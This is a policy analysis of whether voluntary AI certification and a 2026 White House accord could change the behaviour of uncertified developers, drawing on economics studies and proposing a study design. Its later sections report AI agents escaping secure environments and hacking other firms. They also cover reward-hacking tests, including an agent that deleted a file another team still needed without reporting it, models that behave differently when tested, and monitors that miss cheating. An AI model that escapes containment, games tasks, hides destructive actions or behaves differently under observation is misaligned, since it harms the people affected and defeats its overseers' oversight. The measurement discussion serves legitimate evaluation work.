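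A voluntary certification scheme could affect uncertified firms most by changing whether the law covers them. Lawmakers may leave these firms alone if they think certification has solved the problem, or they may extend the standard to every firm if certification gives them one that has already been tested.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that firms can delay a law by voluntarily improving just enough that campaigning for it is no longer worth citizens' time and money. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a law would bring the public benefits worth 100, and a campaign for it would cost 30. Without voluntary action, citizens campaign and gain 70. If firms voluntarily provide benefits worth slightly more than 70, the law would add less than 30, so citizens do not campaign.

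Voluntary action can let firms avoid a law's stricter requirements while leaving the public no worse off than under the law. Maxwell and colleagues show that both sides can benefit under certain conditions. They also found that American firms cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, and they treated higher membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation.

The good outcome depends on citizens judging the voluntary measures correctly. If they believe a scheme provides 71 when it provides only 20, they don't campaign, and the public loses 50 compared with having the law. A certificate that looks stricter than it is could mislead them in this way. Firms can also offer less when a campaign costs more. If a campaign cost 60, voluntary measures worth just over 40 would be enough to prevent one.

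In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In their 2017 draft, they had reported this effect only when nearly all companies joined.

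The experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a programme, not whether legislatures passed laws. Environmental programmes may also be easier to judge than AI safety programmes. Still, the importance of full participation suggests that a few visible firms outside a scheme may keep up the demand for a law. Firms inside the scheme may also come to support a law so that their rivals face the same costs.

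Voluntary action can also raise support for regulation by persuading some people that there is a problem to solve. Experiments on politically contested business practices have found this effect, although it varied with people's political views. In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a firm facing possible regulation improves voluntarily to avoid it, while activists keep up boycotts to make regulation more likely.

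In some markets, a public rule followed a private scheme. The private green-building scheme LEED began in 1998, and a statewide California policy regulating private green building took effect in August 2009. Simcoe and Toffel end their study in 2008 partly because this regulation was coming. They also cite the US government's organic programme, which officials created partly because competing private labels had confused farmers and shoppers. Neither case proves that the private schemes brought the public rules forward, since the same public concern could have produced both.

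Both new state laws borrow from private standards. California's agency must consider existing standards from professional bodies and AI companies when it writes its criteria. Connecticut asks applicants to explain how their methods match guidance from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Lawmakers may therefore copy any weaknesses in private standards along with the useful parts.

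The White House accord could delay binding regulation or lead to it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes an accord under which companies press ahead and police themselves, which fits the theory that voluntary agreements delay regulation. But the administration is considering turning the framework into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Since Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, the findings of Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the accord should do less to satisfy voters than an industry-wide agreement would. The difference may be small if voters hear only that the biggest AI companies have signed.

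The accord has not ended work on legislation so far. Two months after the signing, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a revised FRONTIER Act was before Congress, although this version set no binding federal safety standards. The White House deadlines could help such a bill by giving lawmakers audits and internal standards to examine. They could also give its opponents a reason to wait, first for the January standards and then for the results of the audits, which have no completion deadline.

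## Shared reputation and certificates that prove little

The public usually can't examine an AI developer's records, as courts and insurers can, so an accident at one developer may drive customers away from all of them and bring stricter rules for the whole industry. The firms then share a reputation, much as fishing boats share a stock of fish, and when one developer takes more care, it protects the others too.

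### Why firms neglect a reputation they share

Suppose ten developers of equal size share a reputation. Each can spend $6 million a year on precautions, which prevents accidents that would cost the industry $20 million in lost sales and new restrictions. All ten share that saving equally, so a developer gets back only $2 million of the $6 million it spends. The table gives a developer's yearly gain, in millions of dollars, compared with an industry where nobody takes precautions.

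| What the other nine do | This developer takes precautions | This developer does not |
|---|---|---|
| All take precautions | 14 | 18 |
| None take precautions | −4 | 0 |

A developer is $4 million better off without precautions, whatever the others do, so each has an incentive to do what economists call free riding. If all ten skip precautions, each gains nothing, whereas each would have gained $14 million if all had taken them.

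A large firm has less reason to free-ride. A developer with 40 per cent of the industry's sales would keep $8 million of the $20 million saving, so it would pay for precautions even if nobody else did. Free-riding should therefore be less of a problem in frontier AI, with its few large firms, than in an industry of many small firms, although small AI developers could still free-ride on the large ones.

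An accurate certificate also helps because it lets the public credit the firm that earned it. In the example, a developer would take precautions if it kept slightly more than a fifth of the $20 million and shared the rest equally. Uncertified firms would then lose some of the protection they had gained at their rivals' expense.

### Chemical accidents and share prices

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident also hurt unrelated companies. Insurers, for example, became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even if it posed no danger to the public. In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that every member had to adopt.

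Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how much investors held one firm's accident against other firms. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. For five days after each accident, they tracked the share prices of other firms with chemical operations, 735 firms in all, and compared them with the prices predicted from movements in the whole stock market.

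Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and after the programme began it was negligible. Over the whole period, firms that had accidents lost about 1 per cent on average, so between Bhopal and Responsible Care an accident lowered competitors' share prices about as much as accidents usually lowered the firm's own.

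After Responsible Care began, an accident at a member firm did less damage to other firms' share prices. Members were no better protected from other firms' accidents than non-members, so a company could stay out, avoid the costs and still benefit.

Barnett and King think communication explains the result. Members gave thousands of plant tours and met local officials, so investors and neighbours may have learned less from a later accident. But the researchers did not measure how much each firm communicated. The rise after Bhopal is also less certain than the sample of 735 firms suggests, because only 4 per cent of the observations date from before it, and these probably come from a handful of accidents. The later fall could have happened because people were forgetting Bhopal. The researchers found no significant effect of the time that had passed, but a study of one industry with one crisis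 can't rule this out.

### Responsible Care and pollution

Investors could have become calmer without chemical plants becoming cleaner. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with that expected for a facility of the same size in the same line of business.

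Dirtier firms were more likely to join, as were larger firms, better-known firms and firms that depended more on chemicals. This fits the example of the ten developers, because large and well-known firms have more to lose from a bad shared reputation. Firms with poor records may also have wanted the protection of membership.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms. So the programme may not have slowed members down, but there was no sign that it sped them up.

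More surprisingly, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to firms that had not joined. If so, Responsible Care had a larger effect on the firms outside it than on its members. But the study had no other industry for comparison, and other pressures could have caused the change, such as the government's 33/50 Program to cut toxic releases, which began in 1991.

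Responsible Care gave its members little reason to do more. Its codes contained over 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. Each company assessed its own progress, and by the time of the study the association had not expelled any member for falling short. The founding chairman of the nuclear industry's institute said of the danger its members shared, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." That institute went further than Responsible Care and twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

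The chemical association later disciplined some members, partly because published research had found no effect on pollution. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance. These programmes also rely on outside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

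Together, the two studies suggest that an industry can repair its reputation without its members doing better than anyone else. A weak AI certificate could do the same, reassuring investors and voters about every developer, including those that never applied, and so reducing the pressure on all of them.

### Publicity about a single workplace

Firms behave differently when publicity singles out an offender. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a large enough fine. The unannounced cutoff was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

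*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but more likely to appear in the news. If other workplaces nearby improve more after the larger fine, the publicity is the likely cause. An earlier draft with the same title (Johnson, 2017) reports that the chance of a press release rose by 25 to 30 percentage points at the cutoff.

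An OSHA press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's published study. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. The study's 2017 draft, which counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, put the number at 40 or more.

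Several checks in the draft support this explanation. Nearby workplaces in other sectors did not change, and neither did similar workplaces when Johnson moved the cutoff to an arbitrary amount. Inspections triggered by a death or several serious injuries also became less common, so employers seem to have become safer, not just better at passing inspections. Nor did they concentrate on the rules named in the press release, which suggests they were doing more than learning what inspectors look for.

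Employers seem to have feared that their own violations would be publicised next. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Workers mattered more than customers, however. Workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, probably because workers need some bargaining power to make use of bad publicity. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers, according to slides by Johnson (2022).

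A certifier of AI developers could create similar pressure by publishing its reasons whenever it refused or withdrew a certificate. AI researchers are scarce and can threaten to leave, so they might play the role that unions played for OSHA. But a voluntary certifier can expose only firms that apply, and the more it publishes about failures, the fewer weak firms will risk applying.

Whether other developers improve after an AI accident may therefore depend on whom people blame. If people blame one developer for skipping a common precaution, the others have a reason to check that they take it. If people blame AI companies in general, a careful developer loses about as much as a careless one. General blame seems more likely for a new technology. Barnett and King cite Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who argue that a train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, while a small accident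 in an unfamiliar system can cause a great deal because people take it as a warning of worse to come.

Detailed certificates issued before an accident would make it easier to see what the developer at fault had done differently from other developers. But if that developer was itself certified, the accident could discredit the certificate and hurt the other developers that held it.

### How a weak certificate drives out careful firms

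Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a product from a careful firm and $40 for one from a careless firm, if they could tell the firms apart. Half of all firms are careful. Precautions cost $25 per product, and applying for a certificate costs $10. The certifier passes every careful firm and some careless ones.

| Chance that a careless applicant passes | Price of a certified product | What a careful firm keeps | What a careless firm keeps on average |
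|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $65 | $40, without applying |
| 30% | $86 | $51 | $44 |
| 50% | $80 | $45 | $50 |
| 100% | $70 | $35 | $60 |

An accurate certificate makes it profitable for firms to take precautions. As the certifier becomes laxer, careless firms begin to apply, which lowers the price buyers will pay for any certified product. Careful firms then lose money even though their own products have not changed. Once a careless applicant's chance of passing exceeds about 41 per cent, a firm earns more by dropping its precautions and hoping to pass anyway. If every firm does so and buyers notice, a certified product sells for $40, the same as an uncertified one, and no firm has a reason to apply.

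The damage can also spread to other certificates. Suppose a strict certifier passes only careful firms, a lax one passes every firm, and each has the same number of clients. Buyers who can't tell the two certificates apart will pay $85 for a product with either. The strict certifier's clients lose $15 per product and have a reason to switch to the lax one if it is cheaper. Certifiers can therefore share a reputation, just as the firms they assess can.

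The White House accord could lead to this problem. Desai points out that it does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A buyer who later learned that one assessment was superficial might reasonably trust the other less.

Careful firms do not always leave a weak scheme. King and Lenox looked for evidence that cleaner companies quit Responsible Care to avoid association with dirtier ones, and found none. The cleaner companies may have valued the trade association's other services, or decided that leaving would look worse than staying.

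### TRUSTe's seals

The clearest example of firms joining a certification scheme to hide poor practices comes from the early web. TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold a privacy seal that websites could display on their registration and payment pages. The seal required little beyond what the law or the credit-card networks already required.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs a site offered on separate virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

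Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* examined more than 500,000 popular sites. SiteAdvisor's data marked 5.4 per cent of those with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which are more likely to want a seal. A well-informed visitor who saw the seal should therefore have become slightly more suspicious. Visitors who trusted it would have preferred sites that were less safe on average.

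TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous. It wrote that, on average, 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification, and every site that did had to change something first. Even if this is true, Edelman's finding could still hold. Suppose 15 of every 100 applicants are untrustworthy, and TRUSTe rejects ten of these along with two trustworthy ones. Five of the remaining 88 sites, or 5.7 per cent, are still untrustworthy, which is more than twice the rate among sites without a seal. A certifier that attracts untrustworthy applicants has to reject a large share of them just for its certified sites to be as trustworthy as sites without a seal.

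A better defence of TRUSTe is that SiteAdvisor measured something different from what TRUSTe promised. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still comply with TRUSTe's rules, if its privacy policy allowed this. But most visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of honesty. TRUSTe also rarely found fault with its members after certifying them. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. TRUSTe's own records listed 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, none of which led it to require any change.

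A seal that proves nothing should eventually become worthless, but this can take a long time. Edelman suggests that some users judge a seal by the sites that carried it in the past. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that hoped to avoid government regulation, so worse members that joined later could benefit from the trust these companies had earned. If an AI certificate began with the best-known developers and later admitted weaker ones, the weaker developers could benefit in the same way.

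BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, appeared to give a useful though limited signal of safety, so seals do not have to fail in this way.

### Why sellers may gain from an inaccurate test

Shapiro and Vu show that sellers as a group can sometimes earn more from an inaccurate test of whether they meet a standard than from an accurate one. In their model of two competing sellers, the one whose product looks better can charge only the difference between what buyers would pay for the two products.

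Suppose nine in ten products are worth $100 and the rest $80. With an accurate test, a seller that passes can charge $20 when its rival fails. Now suppose the test returns a random result one time in ten, and nine in ten of those random results are passes. Buyers expect about $99.80 from a product that passed and $81.80 from one that failed. The difference shrinks to $18, so both sellers would prefer the accurate test.

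The result can change if buyers hate disappointment. Suppose each dollar by which a product falls short of their expectations hurts as much as losing two more dollars. A product that failed the inaccurate test is then a gamble, because it might be a good one that failed by mistake but probably isn't. Buyers will pay only about $78.50 for it, and $99.40 for a product that passed. The $20.90 difference is slightly larger than with the accurate test.

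In Shapiro and Vu's laboratory experiments, sellers also earned more with an inaccurate test than with an accurate one. The gain was small when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and large when it ranged from 80 to 100. Sellers of similar products gain more because the test's mistakes set them apart, which softens price competition. Only part of the gain arose because sellers paid for certification too often when the test was accurate.

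If the leading AI developers have similar safety practices, they could likewise gain from a certificate that separates them partly by luck. They would then have little reason to demand better tests, even if none of them intended to deceive anyone. The model gives this worry only limited support, because its sellers can't choose the test or change their quality. And if buyers care only about expected quality, sellers in the model always do better with the accurate test.

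### Who chooses and pays the certifier

A certifier that depends on its clients for income has a more direct reason to be lenient. Edelman (2006) argues that certifiers are unlikely to enforce tough rules if they earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away. LawAI makes a similar objection to laws under which AI developers would choose and pay an independent verification organization (IVO).

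Suppose a certifier charges a developer $450,000 a year and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If a refusal would send the developer to a competitor, refusing costs the certifier $2.25 million. If wrongly passing the developer carries a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the certifier $20 million, the expected loss is $1 million, so the certifier is better off passing it.

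Supporters of IVOs reply that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any government agency, and that competition between them will keep standards up to date. But competition rewards verifiers for giving customers what they want, and Shapiro and Vu cite research in which credit ratings of bonds became less accurate as competition between rating agencies increased. Supporters can also point out that the state could withdraw an IVO's licence, but that threat works only if the state discovers what the verifier missed. Discovering missed violations is also the main difficulty with making auditors repay their fees for them.

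A stronger reply is that a developer will choose a certifier with a reputation for rigour, because a certificate is useless to it if its customers don't believe it. This could work with banks and insurers, which can read an audit report and ask questions about it, but it did not work well with TRUSTe, whose audience was ordinary web users.

The remedies differ in how much of the conflict of interest they remove. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria, state what they left out and accept independent review. These rules would make a lenient audit easier to spot, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. LawAI's proposal for compulsory insurance would go further because it would put the insurer's own money at risk.

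Another remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the firm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed the assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show which mattered most.

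The same approach would be harder to apply to AI developers. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions in a day, but repeating an audit of a developer's internal security could take weeks and require the same confidential access. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors with no ties to the developer, but the field is so small that many qualified auditors will have worked for one of the companies they would assess.

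## How spillovers among AI developers could be measured

No study has yet measured spillovers among AI developers, so the evidence comes from restaurants, palm oil and other markets. The White House accord offers an early opportunity to measure them, because six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by a known date and other large developers have not. But the accord awards no certificate that buyers could use to compare suppliers, so even if a study of it found no spillover, a certificate might still cause one.

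### What each route predicts

Each route should leave a different trace among uncertified developers, but every trace also has an explanation that has nothing to do with audits.

| Route | Sign among uncertified developers | Rival explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast effect | They win fewer contracts when an audited rival also bids, though their models have not changed | The rival has released a better model | Compare bids for the same model with and without an audited rival |
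| Competition on quality | They publish safety frameworks and hire outside testers, or drop both and cut prices | A new law requires the frameworks | Look at precautions that no law requires |
| Racing | They spend fewer days testing a model when an audit delays a rival's release | Better tools have made testing faster | Count the tests as well as the days |
| Displacement | Their use grows most in tasks that audited developers have begun to refuse | They have cut prices or improved their models | Compare growth in restricted and unrestricted tasks |
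| Demands from others | Their new contracts and insurance policies require an outside audit | Lawyers have copied a clause written for another purpose | Compare the clause's date and wording with the audit standard |
| Shared reputation | They lose customers after an accident at an audited developer | The accident revealed a weakness in everyone's models | Compare developers with and without the weakness |
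| Shared knowledge | They adopt tests that auditors have published | Both took the tests from earlier research | Look for the auditors' own code or wording |

Suppose certified developers begin to restrict the use of their models for security research. Over the next six months, use of an uncertified developer's models grows by 30 per cent for security research and by 18 per cent for ordinary coding. A general cause, such as a lower price, should raise both by a similar percentage, so displacement from the certified developers would account for about 12 percentage points of the growth in security research. This estimate would be too high if the uncertified developer had also released a model that was unusually good at security work.

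A new safety framework, a document describing how a company will manage dangerous abilities, is weak evidence of a spillover. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before the accord existed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest developers had weakened key commitments by July 2026. A study that only counted frameworks would therefore have found progress and might have missed weaker commitments in their contents.

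The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that safety frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. An evaluator could record whether the framework of each developer outside the accord had these features before the accord and whether it gained them afterwards.

The order of events can help show which route a spillover took. If customers' demands caused a developer to improve, those demands should appear in its contracts before it adopts new precautions. If it improved because it was losing sales to audited rivals, the losses should come before the improvement. A developer that adopts a published test without losing sales or facing new demands probably did so because it found the test useful.

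### A study built around the accord

Between the signing on 29 September 2026 and the announcement of deadlines on 3 December, outsiders knew that audits were coming but not when. Buyers can respond to an audit's findings only once someone publishes them, and the accord sets no date for publication. An evaluator should record outcomes before the signing, after each deadline, and then every three months for at least two years.

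The study should compare outsiders with close ties to the signatories to outsiders with few ties. As in the palm-oil study, the evaluator needs a separate measure for each kind of tie:

- Customers: the share of an outsider's revenue that comes from customers who also buy from a signatory.
- Auditors: the share of its outside assessments done by firms that also work for a signatory.
- Investors: the share of its equity held by investors with a stake in a signatory.
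- Jurisdiction: the share of its revenue earned in the United States, where the signatories are based.

A developer that scores 60 per cent on customers, 50 on auditors, 10 on investors and 80 on jurisdiction would have an average exposure of 50 per cent. Weighting the four equally is arbitrary, but there are too few firms to estimate how much each tie matters. The evaluator should publish the weights before collecting any outcome data, so that nobody can choose the ones that give the most striking result. The evaluator should also measure outsiders' ties as they were before the signing, since an outsider might hire a signatory's auditor because of the accord.

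Some ties between developers do not fit this list. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI and sells its models, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. If Microsoft adopted a new precaution, the reason might be competition with the signatories or terms agreed with OpenAI. Either way the change would be a spillover, but an evaluator would need to see the contracts to tell which reason applied.

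Suppose that one group of outsiders, with an average exposure of 0.7, improves by 12 points on a safety assessment, and a second group, with an average exposure of 0.2, improves by 5. The first group improved by 7 more points and had 0.5 more exposure, so if the effect is proportional to exposure, an exposure of 1 would add 14 points. The accord then accounts for 9.8 of the first group's 12 points and 2.8 of the second group's 5. The other 2.2 points in each group come from whatever affected all outsiders alike.

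The 7-point difference alone would understate the spillover on the highly exposed group, because the other group responded too. The calculation is useful only if some outsiders have almost no exposure or there is good reason to think that the effect is proportional to exposure. It would not be proportional if, for example, a start-up ignored the accord until its largest customer asked about audits and then changed everything at once.

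### Anticipation, new laws and new models

An outsider that expected customers to ask for audits could have started to improve before the signing. If it had already gained 4 of its 12 points by then, a baseline taken on 29 September would miss a third of the improvement. The change measured from an earlier baseline would include those 4 points, but also the effects of anything else that happened in the meantime.

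In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. Every developer then had reason to take more care. The comparison between outsiders removes the influence of these events only if it was equally strong in both groups, and an American company probably worries more about Congress than a Chinese one does.

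New laws cause the same problem. New York's governor signed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and President Trump issued an order that month aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*. California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, one day after the accord's first deadlines. If American outsiders hire auditors that month, an evaluator will not be able to tell from the date whether they are responding to the accord or to California's law. The evaluator could learn more by comparing outsiders that face the same laws but differ in how many customers they share with the signatories.

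Foreign laws could hide a spillover instead. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI tools for hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If these controls made Chinese developers more careful, the slightly exposed group would improve for reasons unrelated to the accord. The difference between the groups would shrink, and the study might miss a real effect on the highly exposed group.

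New models also make test results hard to compare over time, because abilities, size and training methods all change at once. A more capable agent may find more ways to cheat, so its score could get worse even if its developer took more care. Testers can reduce this problem by running the old and new models on the same test in the same week, and by comparing flagship models separately from cheap ones.

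### Eight outsiders and 56 groupings

The largest obstacle is the small number of developers. In a study with eight outsiders, Microsoft, Amazon and the Canadian developer Cohere would probably count as highly exposed because they sell largely to businesses in North America. The other five, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the French company Mistral, would probably count as slightly exposed.

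Imagine that the three highly exposed developers improve by 12, 9 and 7 points, and the other five by 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The averages are 9.3 and 2.8. A permutation test asks how often a difference this large would appear if exposure made no difference and any three of the eight developers could equally well have been the highly exposed ones. There are 56 ways to choose three developers from eight:

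8! / (3! × 5!) = 56

Of these groupings, only the actual one puts the three largest improvements together. The one-sided p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the highly exposed group, is therefore 1/56, or about 0.018, the smallest value this test can give.

The lowest possible p-value, 1/56 or 0.018, requires every highly exposed developer to improve more than every slightly exposed one. If the best of the slightly exposed developers had improved by 8 points instead of 6, a second grouping would match or beat the actual one, and the p-value would be 2/56, or 0.036. If that developer had improved by 10 points, a third grouping would too, and the p-value would be 3/56, or 0.054. That is above the usual limit of 0.05, so one developer's improvement could decide whether the result counted as significant.

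Uncertified developers might also respond by cutting precautions, so a one-sided test for improvement would overstate the evidence. The usual correction is to double the p-value, which raises the smallest possible value to 0.036. More frequent measurement would make the estimate of each developer's change more precise but would not add developers, so monthly data for a year would give 96 observations but still only 56 possible groupings.

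An evaluator who tests many outcomes will often find an apparent effect by chance. With ten independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 1/56 is about 16 per cent. The evaluator should name the main outcome in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence.

Even the smallest possible p-value, 0.018, would not show that the accord caused the extra improvement at Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, although it would make luck an unlikely explanation. The test treats the eight developers as interchangeable, but these three are highly exposed because of where they operate and whom they sell to. The same facts make them more likely to respond to Congress, to California's law and to large American customers. If those pressures had caused all of their extra improvement, the test would still give 0.018.

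A useful check is to repeat the comparison for a period before the accord, such as the second half of 2025. If the same three developers were already improving faster then, the later difference probably has a cause that predates the accord.

### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the most obvious source of scores for safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The scores run from 0 to 4.3. The evidence cutoff was 3 June, so all the scores describe practices before the accord.

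| Company | Signed the accord | Score, July 2026 | Grade | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

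The five future signatories averaged 1.78 and the four outsiders averaged 0.64. An evaluator who saw the same gap in 2027 might credit the accord, even though selection had produced all of it. Grades were already falling for two of the three outsiders that had an earlier one, so a further fall would be poor evidence that the accord had led them to weaken their safety practices.

The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, probably the two most exposed outsiders. It covers only four outsiders, so an evaluator who counted two as highly exposed would have six possible groupings. The smallest possible one-sided p-value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, so even a perfect result would not be statistically significant. The index would be much more useful for measuring spillovers if it added the missing companies and graded their practices as of mid-2026, using documents from that time.

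Companies can also raise their grades without changing much. The Future of Life Institute advises each one on how to improve its score "with relatively modest effort", and its first recommendation to all four outsiders is to publish a full safety framework. A company could do this without changing its practices. The reviewers provide some protection by criticising frameworks that commit a company to little, but they cannot inspect its internal security or observe its release decisions.

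The index is meant to pressure companies through their reputations, so DeepSeek might improve because it received an F, whether or not anyone had signed an accord. Microsoft and Amazon have not faced that pressure, so adding them to the index during the study could change the behaviour being measured.

### Tests of cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures what models do rather than what developers write. One of its 17 benchmarks covers cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent appears to complete a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

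The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeats each variant five times, and averages the share of runs in which the model cheated. In December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translated news report, gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 from xAI's parent company, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had some of the highest rates.

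The companies that signed the accord have both the best and the worst results. The scores of Google's models differ by almost 55 points, which is probably more than any spillover could change a developer's score. If a study tested a developer's cheapest model one year and its flagship the next, the change of model could determine the result. Small differences also call for caution, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent.

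Gray Swan launched the tracker on 1 December, two months after the signing, but testers can still establish a baseline by running today's test on open-weight models from before the accord, which remain available to download. Evaluators should test closed models from that period soon, because developers can withdraw old versions at any time.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train their models on them. This protection is weaker for closed models, because a tester who uses the developer's ordinary service has to send the scenarios to the developer's computers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that rarely cheats in a test might cheat more often when customers use it. But if a developer trained its model to cheat less everywhere, its lower score would reflect a real improvement.

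Changing a test's instructions can affect the results as much as changing the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent of attempts under the ordinary instructions to 8.5 per cent under the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, although four models cheated more when told not to. Testers must therefore keep the instructions the same to compare results from year to year. Developers could lower their cheating scores by adding similar warnings to every conversation, which would also help customers if the warnings stayed in place outside the test.

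A second series of tests would show whether a change was limited to Gray Swan's scenarios. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cheating in its own evaluations, and for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* it uses an automated monitor to check the record of each run. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. A change in the share of cases missed could distort a trend. If an agent cheated in 20 per cent of runs in both years but the monitor caught four fifths of cases in the first year and three fifths in the second, the measured rate would fall from 16 to 12 per cent.

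Neither series covers how well a company secures its model weights or whether its managers listen to its safety staff. An accord on internal controls could improve both practices without affecting the rate of cheating.

### Reports of incidents

Incidents are closer to what the public cares about, but the available records depend heavily on who reports them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from users' public posts, mainly on sites for programmers, and rates 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and a popular model will attract more of them than an obscure one. If reports about an outsider rose by 30 per cent while use of its models rose by 50 per cent, reports per use would have fallen by 13 per cent.

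Greater openness can also make a developer's behaviour look worse. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 of the cases came from tests of models that developers had shared with METR. A developer outside the accord that responded to it by letting METR test its models might soon have more recorded incidents than one that refused. An evaluator should therefore separate incidents that outside testers found from those that happened to customers, and compare the first kind only among developers with similar amounts of testing.

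### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026, 24 days after the accord was signed, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice tasks. Moonshot was outside the accord but became more cautious soon after it was signed, as one would expect from a spillover.

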